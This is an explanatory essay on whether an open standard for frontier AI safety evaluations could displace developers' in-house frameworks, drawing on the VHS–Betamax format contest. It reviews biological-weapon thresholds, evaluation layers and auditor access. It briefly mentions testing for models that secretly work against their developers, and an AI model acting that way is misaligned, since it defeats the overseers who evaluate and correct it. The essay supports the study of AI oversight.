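# Can an open standard for frontier AI safety evaluations displace proprietary ones, as VHS displaced Betamax?

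## What is a safety evaluation standard, and what would displacing one mean?

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that builds AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Before releasing a model, a developer runs safety evaluations, which are structured tests of whether the model has dangerous abilities, whether it behaves dangerously, and whether its safeguards hold. An evaluation standard is a shared specification of some part of that testing, such as the software that runs it, the questions, or the score that should cause alarm. Developers now mostly use their own specifications. An open standard might replace these by attracting adopters, much as JVC's VHS videotape format attracted manufacturers and overtook Sony's Betamax. Whether the comparison holds depends partly on what there is to replace, and a safety evaluation has more parts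 than a tape format.

### What developers test for

Developers test whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or break into computer systems. They test whether it can carry out long tasks on its own, and in particular whether it can do AI research well enough to speed up the development of its successors. They look for signs of a possible loss of control, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. They also attack their own safeguards, the filters and trained refusals meant to stop misuse, to see whether they fail.

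Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term "safety evaluation" more narrowly in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), to cover tests of a model's propensity to cause harm but not tests of specific capabilities. The wider sense suits a discussion of standards better because a release decision depends on abilities, behaviour and safeguards together.

### One evaluation, from threat to release

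Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, shows one such decision from beginning to end. Anthropic defines two thresholds for the threat of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new one.

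The tests come next, and some of them need people. Specialists in biological and chemical defence worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and scored its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Other tests run automatically: two long virology tasks, a set of virology questions with images (the Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT), and a test of whether the model can design DNA fragments that evade screening at gene-synthesis companies. Anthropic obtained several of these scores with an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacked the trained refusals, because a model that refuses to answer scores badly even if it is capable of answering.

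Anthropic decided in advance what result would be notable on each automated test. The threshold was 0.80 on the long virology tasks, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. The threshold on the VCT was the human experts' average of 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. On the DNA test, even the lower level of concern required the model to satisfy five criteria for all ten target pathogens, and it did so for one. The biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4.

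Anthropic, the model's developer, had to interpret these scores itself because no formula turns them into a verdict. It wrote that it could not say with full confidence whether the model passes CB-1, and treated it as though it did. It judged that the model falls short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take expertise to catch. Its verdict departed further from the score on a test of running influence campaigns. The helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (so easy that it can't distinguish between strong models) and used simulated people as targets. That interpretation may well be right.

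The company then released one model in two forms. Fable 5.1 went to the general public with filters on risky biology and cybersecurity requests, and Mythos 5.1 went to vetted users with some of those filters relaxed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version in November.

Outside readers have found the judgement hard to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the newer model stays below CB-2 but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. MCNAIR, reviewing the decision on Mythos 5.1 from public evidence, pointed out that the decision depended on human-intensive evaluations. An outsider who has the questions can repeat an automated test, but a panel's judgement is much harder to repeat or to write into a standard.

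### When a test becomes a standard

In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) use the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of a standard, an "agreed-upon way to carry out a technical process", which experts develop and a recognised body typically approves and publishes. A test that one company runs is not yet a standard in this sense. In other fields, they argue, people agree on a standard and then evaluate products against it. In AI the evaluations came first, and companies describe them in the language of standards. But there is little agreement on which test suits which purpose, so a developer can pick its tests strategically.

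Standards bodies reach agreement in different ways. The International Organization for Standardization has strict voting rules and requires a balance of interests, while the Internet Engineering Task Force requires only "rough consensus". From around the 1980s, small consortia of private firms also wrote standards, and they worked faster because they consulted fewer people.

Under the strict definition, a single company's framework is not a standard, and neither was Betamax when Sony launched it. But a specification can come to dominate a field without anyone voting for it, so the looser definition is the useful one for discussing a contest over adoption.

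### The five layers

Organisations could agree on any one of five layers of an evaluation and go on disagreeing about the rest.

The most mundane layer is software and result formats. Inspect, for example, is an open-source package from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that runs tests and records the results. This layer matters because it can affect scores. When Anthropic updated its implementation of the VCT to suit newer models, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic did not regard these small differences as meaningful, but two companies that run the same test on different software cannot assume that their scores are comparable.

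Test content means the questions, tasks and scoring rules. One example is the VCT, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety created. Anthropic runs it on its own models.

Thresholds for concern, such as CB-2, set how much is too much. Two developers could run the same tests, get the same scores and still reach opposite decisions because their thresholds differ.

Procedure and access cover how evaluators work and what a developer lets them see. OpenAI published its own specification in September 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the specification defines a "safety claim" as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and a "safety case" as a structured argument, made of such claims, that the company is managing a risk adequately. Assessors would test safeguards with "grey box" access,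 which usually means partial inside knowledge of a system. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. Eight days later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offered an evaluator's version, in which outsiders verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report publicly.

The terms for describing access are also unsettled. Leading companies promised evaluators access like an employee's, but many safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of that promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Neither side can show that the other is wrong without a common definition of employee-level access.

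Auditor qualifications determine who may carry out evaluations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for expertise in how evaluations go wrong and for independence, which among other things rules out holding equity in the company under evaluation. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their closeness to the effective altruism movement, a philanthropic community with a long interest in AI risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that evaluators are weakened by depending on the goodwill of the companies they examine, and that they would need access and finances that stay secure whatever they find.

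### Open and proprietary

A standard is open if anyone may read and implement it on equal terms and no single user controls changes to it. It is proprietary if one owner controls its content, use or revision. A specification can meet some of the conditions for openness and fail others, as an example from each layer shows.

| Layer and example | Who may read it | Who may use it | Who may change it |
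|---|---|---|---|
| Software: Inspect | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone may alter a copy; UK AISI runs the official version |
| Test content: a private set of biology questions | The holder and those it admits | Those it admits | The holder |
| Threshold: CB-2 | Anyone | Any developer could adopt the same line | Anthropic |
| Procedure: OpenAI's principles for assessors | Anyone | Any developer could adopt them | OpenAI |
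| Auditor qualifications: Anthropic's criteria | Anyone | Any developer could adopt them | Anthropic |

Publishing a standard does not by itself make it open. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic was entitled to revise its own policy, but a competitor that had adopted the old wording would have had to follow the change or diverge from it.

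Test content raises the opposite difficulty, because publishing a test can spoil it. A model that has trained on a test's questions may score higher than it would on unseen ones, which evaluators call contamination. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore suggests keeping questions or answers private. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union. Biological and cyber questions can also be dangerous to publish. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to be explicit about what they are testing for and in what context. UK AISI summarises the Canadian position as a case for maximum transparency with "selective disclosure", which withholds hazardous datasets and methods for breaking safeguards. Under a strict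 definition of openness, no good test of weapons knowledge can be open. The nearest workable alternative would have a public design and scoring rules, with the questions available on equal terms to any evaluator who meets published conditions.

### Compatibility and certification

Videotape formats were compatibility standards, which make products work together. A VHS cassette would not play in a Betamax machine, so buyers had a reason to care what others chose. A certification standard attests to a quality that outsiders cannot easily observe, as a hallmark does for the purity of silver. For example, nobody can tell from chatting with Fable 5.1 whether Anthropic was right about CB-2.

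Safety evaluation needs both compatibility and certification standards. Software and result formats are mainly a matter of compatibility, since a test written for one package should run wherever that package does. Thresholds and auditors' qualifications are mainly a matter of certification. Test content and procedure serve both purposes, which can conflict. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to grade all answers the same way but not always to use the same prompts. Identical prompts make models easier to compare, but they may underestimate a dangerous model, because a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what it could do with a better one.

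Certification also raises the question of stringency, meaning how hard a standard is to meet. Everyone benefits when a tape format is easy for manufacturers to adopt, but the public learns very little from a safety certificate that every developer can obtain without effort. The number of adopters is therefore a fair measure of a format's success, but on its own it is a poor measure of success for a safety threshold.

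### What displacement would mean

The closest equivalent to Betamax in safety evaluation is probably each developer's in-house framework, since no single company owns a standard for the whole field. Anthropic, for example, ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, who says of the general practice that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one such framework 77% for transparency about results but only 50% for replication by third parties, because the developer promised to publish materials but did not require anyone outside the company to repeat the tests.

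The incumbent could also be a commercial scheme, in which a firm sells testing or certification against criteria it owns, or the standard of a closed group. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, has described a two-stage process common among its members. Their internal teams assess a model's capabilities and then its mitigations, and third parties may support either stage. The description is public, but outsiders have no evident vote on the practice.

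Could a specification that anyone may read and implement, and that no single user controls, take over work that in-house frameworks, commercial schemes or club standards now do on a given layer? If it did, would that be because of its technical merit, because a growing coalition drew others in, or because of outside compulsion?

An open standard could displace proprietary ones to different degrees. In the weakest form, a developer runs the shared standard alongside its own and remains free to make its own decisions. Outside evidence already has roughly this status. Mowshowitz reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially as much as 3. Anthropic had cited the absence of a sustained twofold acceleration as one reason Mythos 5.1 did not cross its threshold for automated research.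 It decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold either. Mowshowitz objected, but the decision was Anthropic's.

A shared standard is preferred when the developer follows it wherever it conflicts with the developer's own standard, and has to justify any departure. This can be distinguished from using the two side by side only when their results disagree, so a list of companies that have signed up to a shared standard cannot show that they prefer it.

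The strongest degree of displacement is sole basis, where the developer releases or withholds a model on the standard's result alone. This would require more than shared software and questions. In the biology case, Anthropic had expert ratings, automated scores and a written threshold, but still had to decide how to interpret them together. A sole-basis standard would have to specify how to interpret such evidence, or name someone other than the developer to do it.

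## How did VHS overtake Betamax?

Sony put the first Betamax on sale in Japan in the spring of 1975, and JVC followed with VHS in October 1976. Production of VHS machines passed that of Beta machines in 1978, and by the end of the 1980s Sony and its partners had stopped making Beta recorders. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992), which draws on company interviews, Japanese histories and the trade press, argues that a few decisions between mid-1974 and 1977 largely decided the outcome. People still disagree about how far technical merit, licensing or alliances explain it.

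### A shared ancestor

Ampex, a small Californian company, invented a video recorder for television stations in 1956. It cost more than $50,000, and several Japanese companies spent the 1960s making such machines smaller and cheaper. In 1971 Sony produced the U-Matic, which held its three-quarter-inch tape in a cassette. The U-Matic was too large and expensive for most homes, but schools and other institutions bought it.

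Sony launched the U-Matic after agreeing with JVC and JVC's parent company, Matsushita, to treat the design as a common standard for institutional machines. As part of that deal, the three signed a cross-licence in 1970 that let each use the others' video-recording patents. Betamax and VHS both came out of this shared work. Each was roughly a U-Matic shrunk to half-inch tape, and their cost and performance were close from the start. The cross-licence presumably also made it harder for Sony to use patents to keep the other two out of the home market.

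As early as 1970, Sony seemed ready to introduce a smaller machine that recorded more densely. Matsushita and JVC could not yet mass-produce it, so the three companies settled on the U-Matic, with its wide tape and big cassette. Sony's engineers were convinced that this compromise had hurt them, and Sony thought it could otherwise have entered the home market earlier.

JVC's leadership grew pessimistic about home video and withdrew most of its support, according to ETHW's *Development of VHS, a World Standard for Home Video Recording, 1976*, a page on an engineering history site. A team under Shizuo Takano and Yuma Shiraishi began work on VHS in 1971 anyway, with twelve goals that included two hours of recording, easy production, and compatibility with other manufacturers' products. The page commemorates a plaque at a JVC plant and may overstate the company's foresight, but Cusumano and colleagues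 also found that JVC had designed for two hours of recording before it saw the Betamax.

### Sony looks for followers

In mid-1974, companies around the world had six incompatible home formats in late stages of development. Sony's was well ahead, and JVC needed about two more years to get to where Sony stood at the end of 1974. But Sony's leaders understood that no single producer could establish a world standard, however good its design. They most wanted Matsushita as an ally, which had a vast sales network in Japan and sold under brands such as Panasonic and National. Matsushita usually let a more inventive company launch a product first, then brought out a cheaper version six months to a year later.

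In September 1974, Sony showed a Betamax prototype to RCA, one of the largest American television makers, and proposed "joint development" of a home format to Matsushita and JVC. Sony had already begun tooling up its factory for the Betamax, so any change to the design would have required expensive changes to the equipment. The prospective partners could see that Sony meant to go ahead with or without them. NYU Stern's *Betamax and VHS* (2002), a short teaching case, reports that Konosuke Matsushita, the founder of Matsushita, was unhappy that nobody had consulted him about the design.

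RCA objected to the Betamax's one-hour playing time. Early in 1974 it had lent or given 200 of its own recorders to American customers as a market test, and it had concluded that a home machine needed at least two hours. RCA's executives recognised that Sony's engineering was far better than their own and cancelled their recorder, but they did not adopt the Betamax. When Sony demonstrated the Betamax to Matsushita and JVC in December, Matsushita also doubted that an hour was enough, and the demonstration strengthened JVC's commitment to its own rival machine.

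The Betamax went on sale in Japan for 229,800 yen, about $800. In July 1975 Hitachi asked Sony for a licence. Sony refused, saying the Betamax was not yet perfected, though it had been selling the machine for some months. The excuse had some basis, since Sony was by then working on a two-hour version. Cusumano and colleagues think Sony was still waiting for Matsushita to adopt the format.

Hitachi also had very little experience making video recorders. Until it could produce its own, it needed a supplier to build complete machines that it could sell under the Hitachi name. Sony had never done this kind of work, known as original equipment manufacturing (OEM). It preferred to build its own name and disliked sharing the benefits of its inventions with other distributors. Its chairman, Akio Morita, said in February 1976 that "Sony is not an OEM manufacturer".

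A lack of capacity does not explain the refusal, since Sony could make more than 7,000 machines a month at the time. JVC later took Hitachi on when it could make only 2,000 to 3,000 a month, and committed a large part of that output to Hitachi. Morita came to regard Sony's approach as a mistake and wrote that he and his co-founder Masaru Ibuka should have worked harder to gather a "family" of companies around Betamax.

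### JVC recruits partners

JVC told Matsushita in the spring of 1975 that it had a competing format, and over the following months it showed a prototype to Matsushita and then to other companies. Hitachi joined in December, five months after Sony had turned it away. In January 1976 JVC approached Sharp and Mitsubishi Electric. Hitachi helped to persuade them, and both had agreed by the autumn. Hitachi also tried to recruit Toshiba and Sanyo for JVC but failed. JVC only began preparing its own factory for VHS in May 1976, so it was gathering an adopter coalition (a group of companies committed to the same standard) while the design could still change.

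JVC was willing to build machines for its partners. It began supplying Hitachi in December 1976 and Sharp and Mitsubishi in early 1977, so all three could sell VHS recorders before they had learned to make them. Hitachi started its own production in January 1978 and Mitsubishi in May. JVC had also kept the design simple, with fewer components and assembly steps than the Betamax. This appealed to companies that planned to manufacture under licence, some of which seem to have doubted that they could mass-produce Sony's machine.

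JVC also gave its partners some say over the format, whereas Sony had offered the same companies a finished machine. JVC's managers were deliberately polite, asking other companies to adopt "the best system we are all working on" rather than VHS by name. This was a sales pitch, but JVC did let its partners help to lengthen the recording time and add features, and Matsushita's comments on the prototype sped up its completion.

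Although Matsushita was JVC's parent company, it did not publicly adopt VHS until January 1977. It had its own home format, VX, and put VX machines on sale in September 1975 and again in May 1976. JVC offered to supply it with VHS recorders, but Matsushita's sales network needed far more than JVC could make. Matsushita spent at least 14 months studying how to manufacture VHS before adopting it. During that time, Sony tried again to make Beta the common standard. Top executives of the two companies met in March 1976 to discuss the idea, and Matsushita showed Sony the VHS prototype for the first time.

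### The ministry's attempt at a settlement

In the summer of 1976, Sony and JVC each asked Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) to back their own format. In July, Sony also demonstrated its latest machine to seven companies, including Matsushita and JVC.

MITI's officials wanted a single standard and leaned towards Sony's Betamax because it was already on the market. They proposed that JVC adopt it, and also suggested that the two companies negotiate and settle on either format or a combination of the two. The companies accepted neither proposal. The proposals weren't binding, and they probably came too late. Sony had been selling Betamax recorders for more than a year, while JVC had promised VHS to Hitachi and begun preparing its factory. Each company would have had to discard a good deal of work, and JVC would also have had to break its promise to Hitachi.

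MITI's preference may still have influenced the undecided companies, though the record is inconclusive. Toshiba and Sanyo, which had been selling a joint format called V-Code, announced in February 1977 that they were switching to Beta. Hitachi, Sharp, Mitsubishi and Matsushita waited for VHS. JVC unveiled its first machine, the HR-3300, on September 9, 1976. It went on sale in Japan on October 31, according to the Science Museum Group's *JVC HR-3300 VHS Video Recorder*.

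VHS started out more expensive than Betamax, but it recorded for longer. JVC listed the two-hour HR-3300 at 256,000 yen in the same month that Sony brought out a simplified Betamax at 215,000 yen. Sony matched the two-hour recording time five months later, in March 1977, but its two-hour Betamax was not compatible with the one-hour model.

### A machine that could record a football game

Neither side had yet secured the American market, and managers at Matsushita believed that whoever took the largest share of it would dominate the world market. RCA and Zenith, the leaders in colour television, were the most important distributors because shops would sell recorders alongside television sets. After RCA turned Sony down, Sony agreed early in 1977 to build machines for Zenith to sell under the Zenith name, giving up the position Morita had firmly stated about a year earlier.

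JVC had offered to supply RCA in late 1976. RCA declined because JVC could not make enough machines, and Matsushita, which could, took over the negotiations. In February 1977 RCA told Matsushita that it wanted a recorder that "could record a football game". An American football broadcast lasts about three hours, so the two-hour VHS machine could not record a whole game.

Matsushita put 70 engineers on the problem. As Sony had done to double the Betamax's playing time, they halved the width of each recorded track and ran the tape more slowly, so the same length of tape held four hours instead of two. The work took two months, and within six months Matsushita could make 10,000 of the new machines a month. By the end of March it had agreed to supply RCA with about 50,000 of them before the end of the year.

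People at JVC called the four-hour machine a "bastardization" of VHS because its narrower tracks and slower tape made the picture worse. JVC refused to work with Matsushita on it. In August 1977 JVC did build a machine that could run at both speeds, chiefly to satisfy the companies it supplied, but it didn't sell one under its own brand until mid-1979. JVC was the format's sponsor, the firm that owned the standard and stood to gain if others adopted it. Yet an American distributor had asked for the most important change, and Matsushita had made it over the objections of the format's designers. Matsushita was JVC's parent as well as its partner, so an ordinary licensee might not have been able to do the same.

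The American trade weekly Television Digest (1977) reported RCA's decision to back VHS on April 4 and expected a competitive battle, with prices possibly falling to mass-market levels within a year. GE, Sylvania, Magnavox and Curtis Mathes all joined the VHS group during 1977. American distributors had previously had no preference between the formats, but these companies reasoned that whichever one RCA chose would probably dominate. This was the contest's first bandwagon, in which each new adopter gave the next one more reason to join. It started among manufacturers and distributors, when very few households owned a recorder of either kind.

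RCA cut its prices in August 1977 to undercut Sony. Zenith, which was paying Sony about $100 more for each Beta machine than RCA was paying Matsushita for each VHS machine, demanded new terms. Sony and Zenith took more than two months to match RCA's prices, and even longer to extend Beta's playing time. Sony introduced a three-hour recorder in October 1978 and didn't pass four hours until March 1979, about a year and a half after Matsushita. During that time, VHS distributors could present Beta as deficient in playing time, which every buyer could understand.

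### What the two groups could make and sell

The companies in the VHS group of 1977 had a larger share of colour television sales than those in the Beta group in both Japan and the United States. In Japan the VHS companies held nearly 60% of sales, against 37% for Sony, Toshiba and Sanyo. In the United States the VHS brands held 49% and the Beta brands 41%. The groups were almost even among the world's ten largest consumer electronics companies, where VHS members had sold 26.6% of all colour televisions in 1976 and Beta members 25.8%, but JVC and its partners had done better with smaller brands.

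JVC then won most of the available business in Europe. Philips, the market leader there, was still selling recorders based on its 1972 technology, and most of the other European companies that had sold them had given up by 1975. JVC and its Japanese partners agreed on a version of VHS for European television in 1977. JVC offered to supply finished machines in the modest quantities that European companies wanted, and signed up Telefunken, Thomson, Thorn and Nordmende, among others. Philips brought out a new format, the V-2000, in 1980. Cusumano and colleagues say it had impressive technical features but came too late and cost too much.

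Matsushita's investment in factories gave VHS its lead in production. By 1978 Matsushita could produce 100,000 recorders a month, more than all other Japanese manufacturers put together. Sony could produce 45,000, JVC 20,000, Toshiba and Sanyo 10,000 each, and Hitachi 6,000. Demand was growing faster than producers could meet it, so the group that could deliver more machines gained share for that reason alone. Sony's share of the two formats' production fell from 51% in 1977 to 28% in 1978.

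The figures below come from the same study. The production shares leave out other formats such as Philips's.

| Measure | Beta | VHS | Beta's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines produced, 1975 | 20,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Machines produced, 1977 | 424,000 | 339,000 | 56% |
| Machines produced, 1978 | 594,000 | 878,000 | 40% |
| Machines produced, 1984 | 6.0 million | 23.5 million | 20% |
| Machines produced, 1985 | 3.4 million | 41.0 million | 8% |
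| Monthly production capacity in Japan, 1978 | 65,000 | 126,000 | 34% |
| Firms in the group, 1983–84 | 12 | 40 | 23% |

Beta's output grew every year until 1984, when it was about ten times its 1978 level, but its share fell in each of those years. Anyone at Sony who looked only at the company's own sales would have seen a successful product for most of the contest. Zenith, Sears and Fisher are counted in both groups of firms. Sears bought VHS machines from Hitachi and Beta machines from Sanyo. A distributor could hedge this way more easily than a household with a single recorder could.

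### Films and rental shops

Most early owners used their recorders to tape television programmes and watch them later. Blank cassettes were easy to find in either format, so a format's popularity mattered little to these owners unless they wanted to swap tapes with friends. It mattered much more to people who wanted to buy or rent films.

In August 1977, Magnetic Video was offering 100 films from 20th Century Fox in both formats (Television Digest, 1977). But in the late 1970s three-quarters of American recorder owners bought no prerecorded tapes, and as late as 1983, 40% never used them. Forecasters in 1980 and 1981 typically expected demand for recorders to level off when 15 to 30% of households had one. At least one leading American firm decided in 1982 that consumers would not want to rent tapes.

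RCA was more optimistic because it was developing a videodisc player and had thought about the market for films. In 1978 it gave away two Magnetic Video cassettes and membership of that company's film club with every recorder. Magnetic Video soon found that most of its growth was in VHS, and expanded until it could copy 2.4 VHS tapes for every Beta tape. Matsushita helped by developing high-speed copying equipment and supplying cheap tape decks. Sony formed a similar alliance with Video Corporation of America in 1979, but that company continued to promote VHS as well. By one estimate, VHS accounted for 70 to 90% of American cassette dealers' revenue in late 1980, while it made up 66% of that year's recorder production. VHS's lead may therefore already have been larger in cassette revenue than in recorder production, though the first figure is American and the second covers machines for export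 worldwide.

Many British families rented their television sets, and they began renting recorders and tapes too. JVC and Hitachi had formed links with the two leading rental companies, Thorn and Granada, which therefore favoured VHS tapes. By 1983, 29% of British households had a recorder, compared with 12% in Japan and 10% in the United States. When Granada began opening rental shops in America in 1980, it stocked only VHS.

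The American market then grew much faster than forecasters had expected. Recorders reached 30% of homes by 1985, and sales and rentals of recorded tapes doubled every year from 1982 to 1986. This growth set off a second bandwagon, in which shops stocked the format most of their customers owned, and the larger choice of VHS films led new buyers to choose VHS recorders, which gave shops a reason to stock still more VHS. Smithsonian Magazine's *This Revolutionary but Largely Forgotten Video Recorder Debuted 50 Years Ago* describes Betamax owners who went to rent a film and found that the shop did not have it in their format.

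VHS overtook Beta in 1978, when most owners did not buy recorded tapes and hardly anyone rented them, so the common account that films decided the contest does not fit the dates. Cusumano and colleagues conclude that VHS would probably have won even without the rental boom, and that the boom hastened Beta's end and ensured that it could not survive as a second format. The first conclusion seems well supported, at least in that VHS already had a large and growing lead. The second is harder to test. Without the boom, Beta might have kept a smaller market among people who cared about recording broadcasts well, but Sony would have needed a lasting advantage to keep them, and Matsushita and JVC usually matched its new features within months.

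### Zenith changes sides

Zenith, the leading American colour television brand, had been Sony's most important ally in the United States. On January 2, Television Digest (1984) reported that Zenith would drop its Sony-built Beta line and sell VHS recorders made by JVC from March. The move had long been expected, and Zenith was believed to have quietly sold off almost all its Beta stock.

Sony's deal with Zenith was its first big contract to build machines for another brand, and both companies chafed at it. Many senior people at Sony thought Zenith had never promoted the recorders hard enough. Zenith had reportedly chosen Sony in 1977 partly for political reasons, since it was pursuing legal actions against Japanese television makers and Sony was the only major one it had not accused. A trade weekly traced Beta's decline to RCA's four-hour VHS machine, which appeared less than two months after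 Zenith first showed its Beta line to distributors.

Beta production peaked in the year Zenith left and fell by 44% the next year. Sony held out until January 1988, when it announced it would add VHS recorders to its range. By then VHS had more than 90% of sales, and most video shops carried few or no Beta tapes, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Sony to Expand Its VCR Line to Include VHS".

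## Was it technical merit, licensing or the coalition that decided it?

JVC gathered far more partners for VHS than Sony did for Betamax, but the popular story of their contest is wrong about openness and doubtful about quality. In that story, Sony kept a superior format to itself and lost to a cheaper, open one. Ma (2026), in *The war between competing AI models could end up more like Apple*, reported a version by Adrian Cox, a Deutsche Bank analyst, who was comparing AI models that anyone can download with models that companies keep closed. In Cox's version, Betamax was the better technology, and VHS won because JVC licensed it broadly.

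### Both formats had owners

VHS was a proprietary standard with many licensees. JVC owned it, licensed it to other companies, and was itself one of the largest manufacturers using it. Sony licensed Betamax too. Toshiba, Sanyo and Zenith adopted it in February 1977, Pioneer and Aiwa in April, and NEC in November. The mistaken belief that Sony kept Betamax to itself has reached the academic literature. *Strategies for Tomorrow's 'Winners-Take-Some' Digital Goods Markets* (Kemerer, Liu and Smith, 2013) gives Betamax as an example of a company refusing to license in order to remain the only manufacturer. The mistake may come from Sony's refusal to license Betamax to Hitachi in 1975.

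JVC recruited partners earlier than Sony and offered them more. It had Hitachi's commitment ten months before VHS went on sale, while Sony's first outside adopters came almost two years after Betamax went on sale. JVC also built far more machines for other companies to sell. In Cusumano and colleagues' list of group members for 1983–84, JVC supplied 11 other brands and its partners supplied another 21. Sony supplied only Pioneer and Zenith, while Toshiba and Sanyo supplied five more brands. JVC also let its partners change the design.

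By then the VHS group had 40 members and the Beta group 12, but VHS had already been ahead for five years, and some companies presumably joined because it was winning. The totals therefore overstate the effect of recruitment. Only commitments made before 1978 could have caused the lead.

### What each explanation predicts

If technical merit decided the contest, VHS should have offered something buyers wanted and could not get from Beta, and sales should have tracked the size of that advantage. Partners would then have joined VHS because it was the better product.

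If chance decided the format war, small early events gave VHS a self-reinforcing lead. In that case, Beta could just as easily have won, and different countries might have settled on different formats.

If the coalition decided the outcome, we would expect partners to have committed to VHS before it led in sales, and the two formats to have been close enough in performance for factories and distributors to make the difference. We would also expect that Sony could have changed the result by making different decisions.

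### The case for playing time

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that VHS gave buyers what they wanted. The two machines were technically so alike that when Sony's representatives saw VHS demonstrated in 1976, they thought it was a copy of the Betamax. The important difference was the size of the cassette. Sony wanted one no bigger than a paperback book, so it would be easy to carry. Matsushita had recently failed with a recorder called AutoVision, blamed its thirty-minute tapes, and concluded that a machine must be able to record a whole film.

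The larger VHS cassette held more tape, so a VHS machine could play for longer than a Beta machine at the same tape speed, or match its playing time at a higher speed, which gives a better picture. RCA advertised its first VHS machine with the words "Four hours. $1000. SelectaVision." Zenith reduced its own Beta recorder to $996 in reply, but VHS took the lead in American sales a few months later.

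Tests don't clearly show Beta's supposed advantage in picture quality. Of four reviews in the magazine Consumer Reports, two rated the VHS picture better, one rated Beta's better, and one found no difference. Cusumano and colleagues think Beta may have been slightly better. According to the Independent Institute's summary of Liebowitz and Margolis's later book, Beta had the technically better picture, but buyers couldn't see the difference on the televisions of the late 1970s. Picture quality is therefore weak evidence that the market chose the worse machine.

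Playing times give the merit explanation some support. These are the longest available on each format, based on the dates in Cusumano and colleagues' study.

| Period | Beta | VHS |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1975 to October 1976 | 1 hour | not yet on sale |
| October 1976 to March 1977 | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| March to October 1977 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| October 1977 to October 1978 | 2 hours | 4 hours |
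| October 1978 to March 1979 | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| March to August 1979 | 4.5 hours | 4 hours |
| From August 1979 | 4.5 hours | 6 hours |

VHS overtook Beta in 1978, when it offered twice the playing time for most of the year, as the merit explanation predicts. For five months in 1979 the longest-playing recorder was a Betamax, but Beta's share of production still fell from 40% in 1978 to 39% in 1979 and 34% in 1980. Five months is a short test, though, and VHS distributors had already spent well over a year telling customers that Beta tapes ran out too soon.

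Cusumano and colleagues conclude that neither format had more than a brief advantage in features, prices or picture quality. Sony was losing share even as it introduced most of the new features, including the first wireless remote control, high-fidelity sound and camera with a built-in recorder. Matsushita had high-fidelity sound one month after Sony, and JVC had a combined camera and recorder eight months after. Liebowitz and Margolis could answer that buyers cared mainly about recording time. They could also point out that the cassettes never changed size, so Sony always had less room for tape, even when its machines briefly caught up on recording time.

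Liebowitz and Margolis are less convincing when they dismiss strategy. They argue that aggressive licensing or pricing can't explain the outcome because each side quickly matched the other's prices and promotion. But Sony was slow to match both RCA's price cut and the four-hour machine, in a market that was doubling about every year. They also make Beta's collapse look faster than it was. They put its world share at 12% in 1983 and report that every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS by 1984. Cusumano and colleagues put Beta at 25% of production in 1983, with Toshiba and NEC still in its group.

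### Luck and lock-in

The economist Brian Arthur used the videotape contest to illustrate a different idea in his 1990 Scientific American article, "Positive Feedbacks in the Economy". In Arthur's account, the two formats came out at about the same time with roughly equal market shares. Luck, outside circumstances and corporate manoeuvring shifted those shares until VHS happened to get ahead, and then its lead grew by itself. Nobody could have predicted the winner at the start. Arthur added that the market had not reached the best outcome if Beta really was technically superior, a condition that people often omit when they retell the story.

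Economists call an outcome path dependent when it depends on what happened earlier, but Liebowitz and Margolis object that the term covers claims of very different strength. A market might settle by accident on one of two equally good formats, which would do no harm. It might also settle on a format that later proves worse, though nobody could have known at the time. The market makes an avoidable mistake only when it misses a better alternative that people knew about and could feasibly have adopted. For example, most buyers might have preferred Beta but wrongly assumed that everyone else wanted VHS. Liebowitz and Margolis find no evidence of this.

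Arthur's account is also wrong about the start of the contest. Betamax went on sale about eighteen months before VHS and still made up 61% of the two formats' combined production in 1976. If early leads always grew, Sony would have won. Its lead was too small to lock anyone in, since fewer than 200,000 Betamaxes existed at the end of 1976 and the two groups went on to make about 240 million recorders by 1988.

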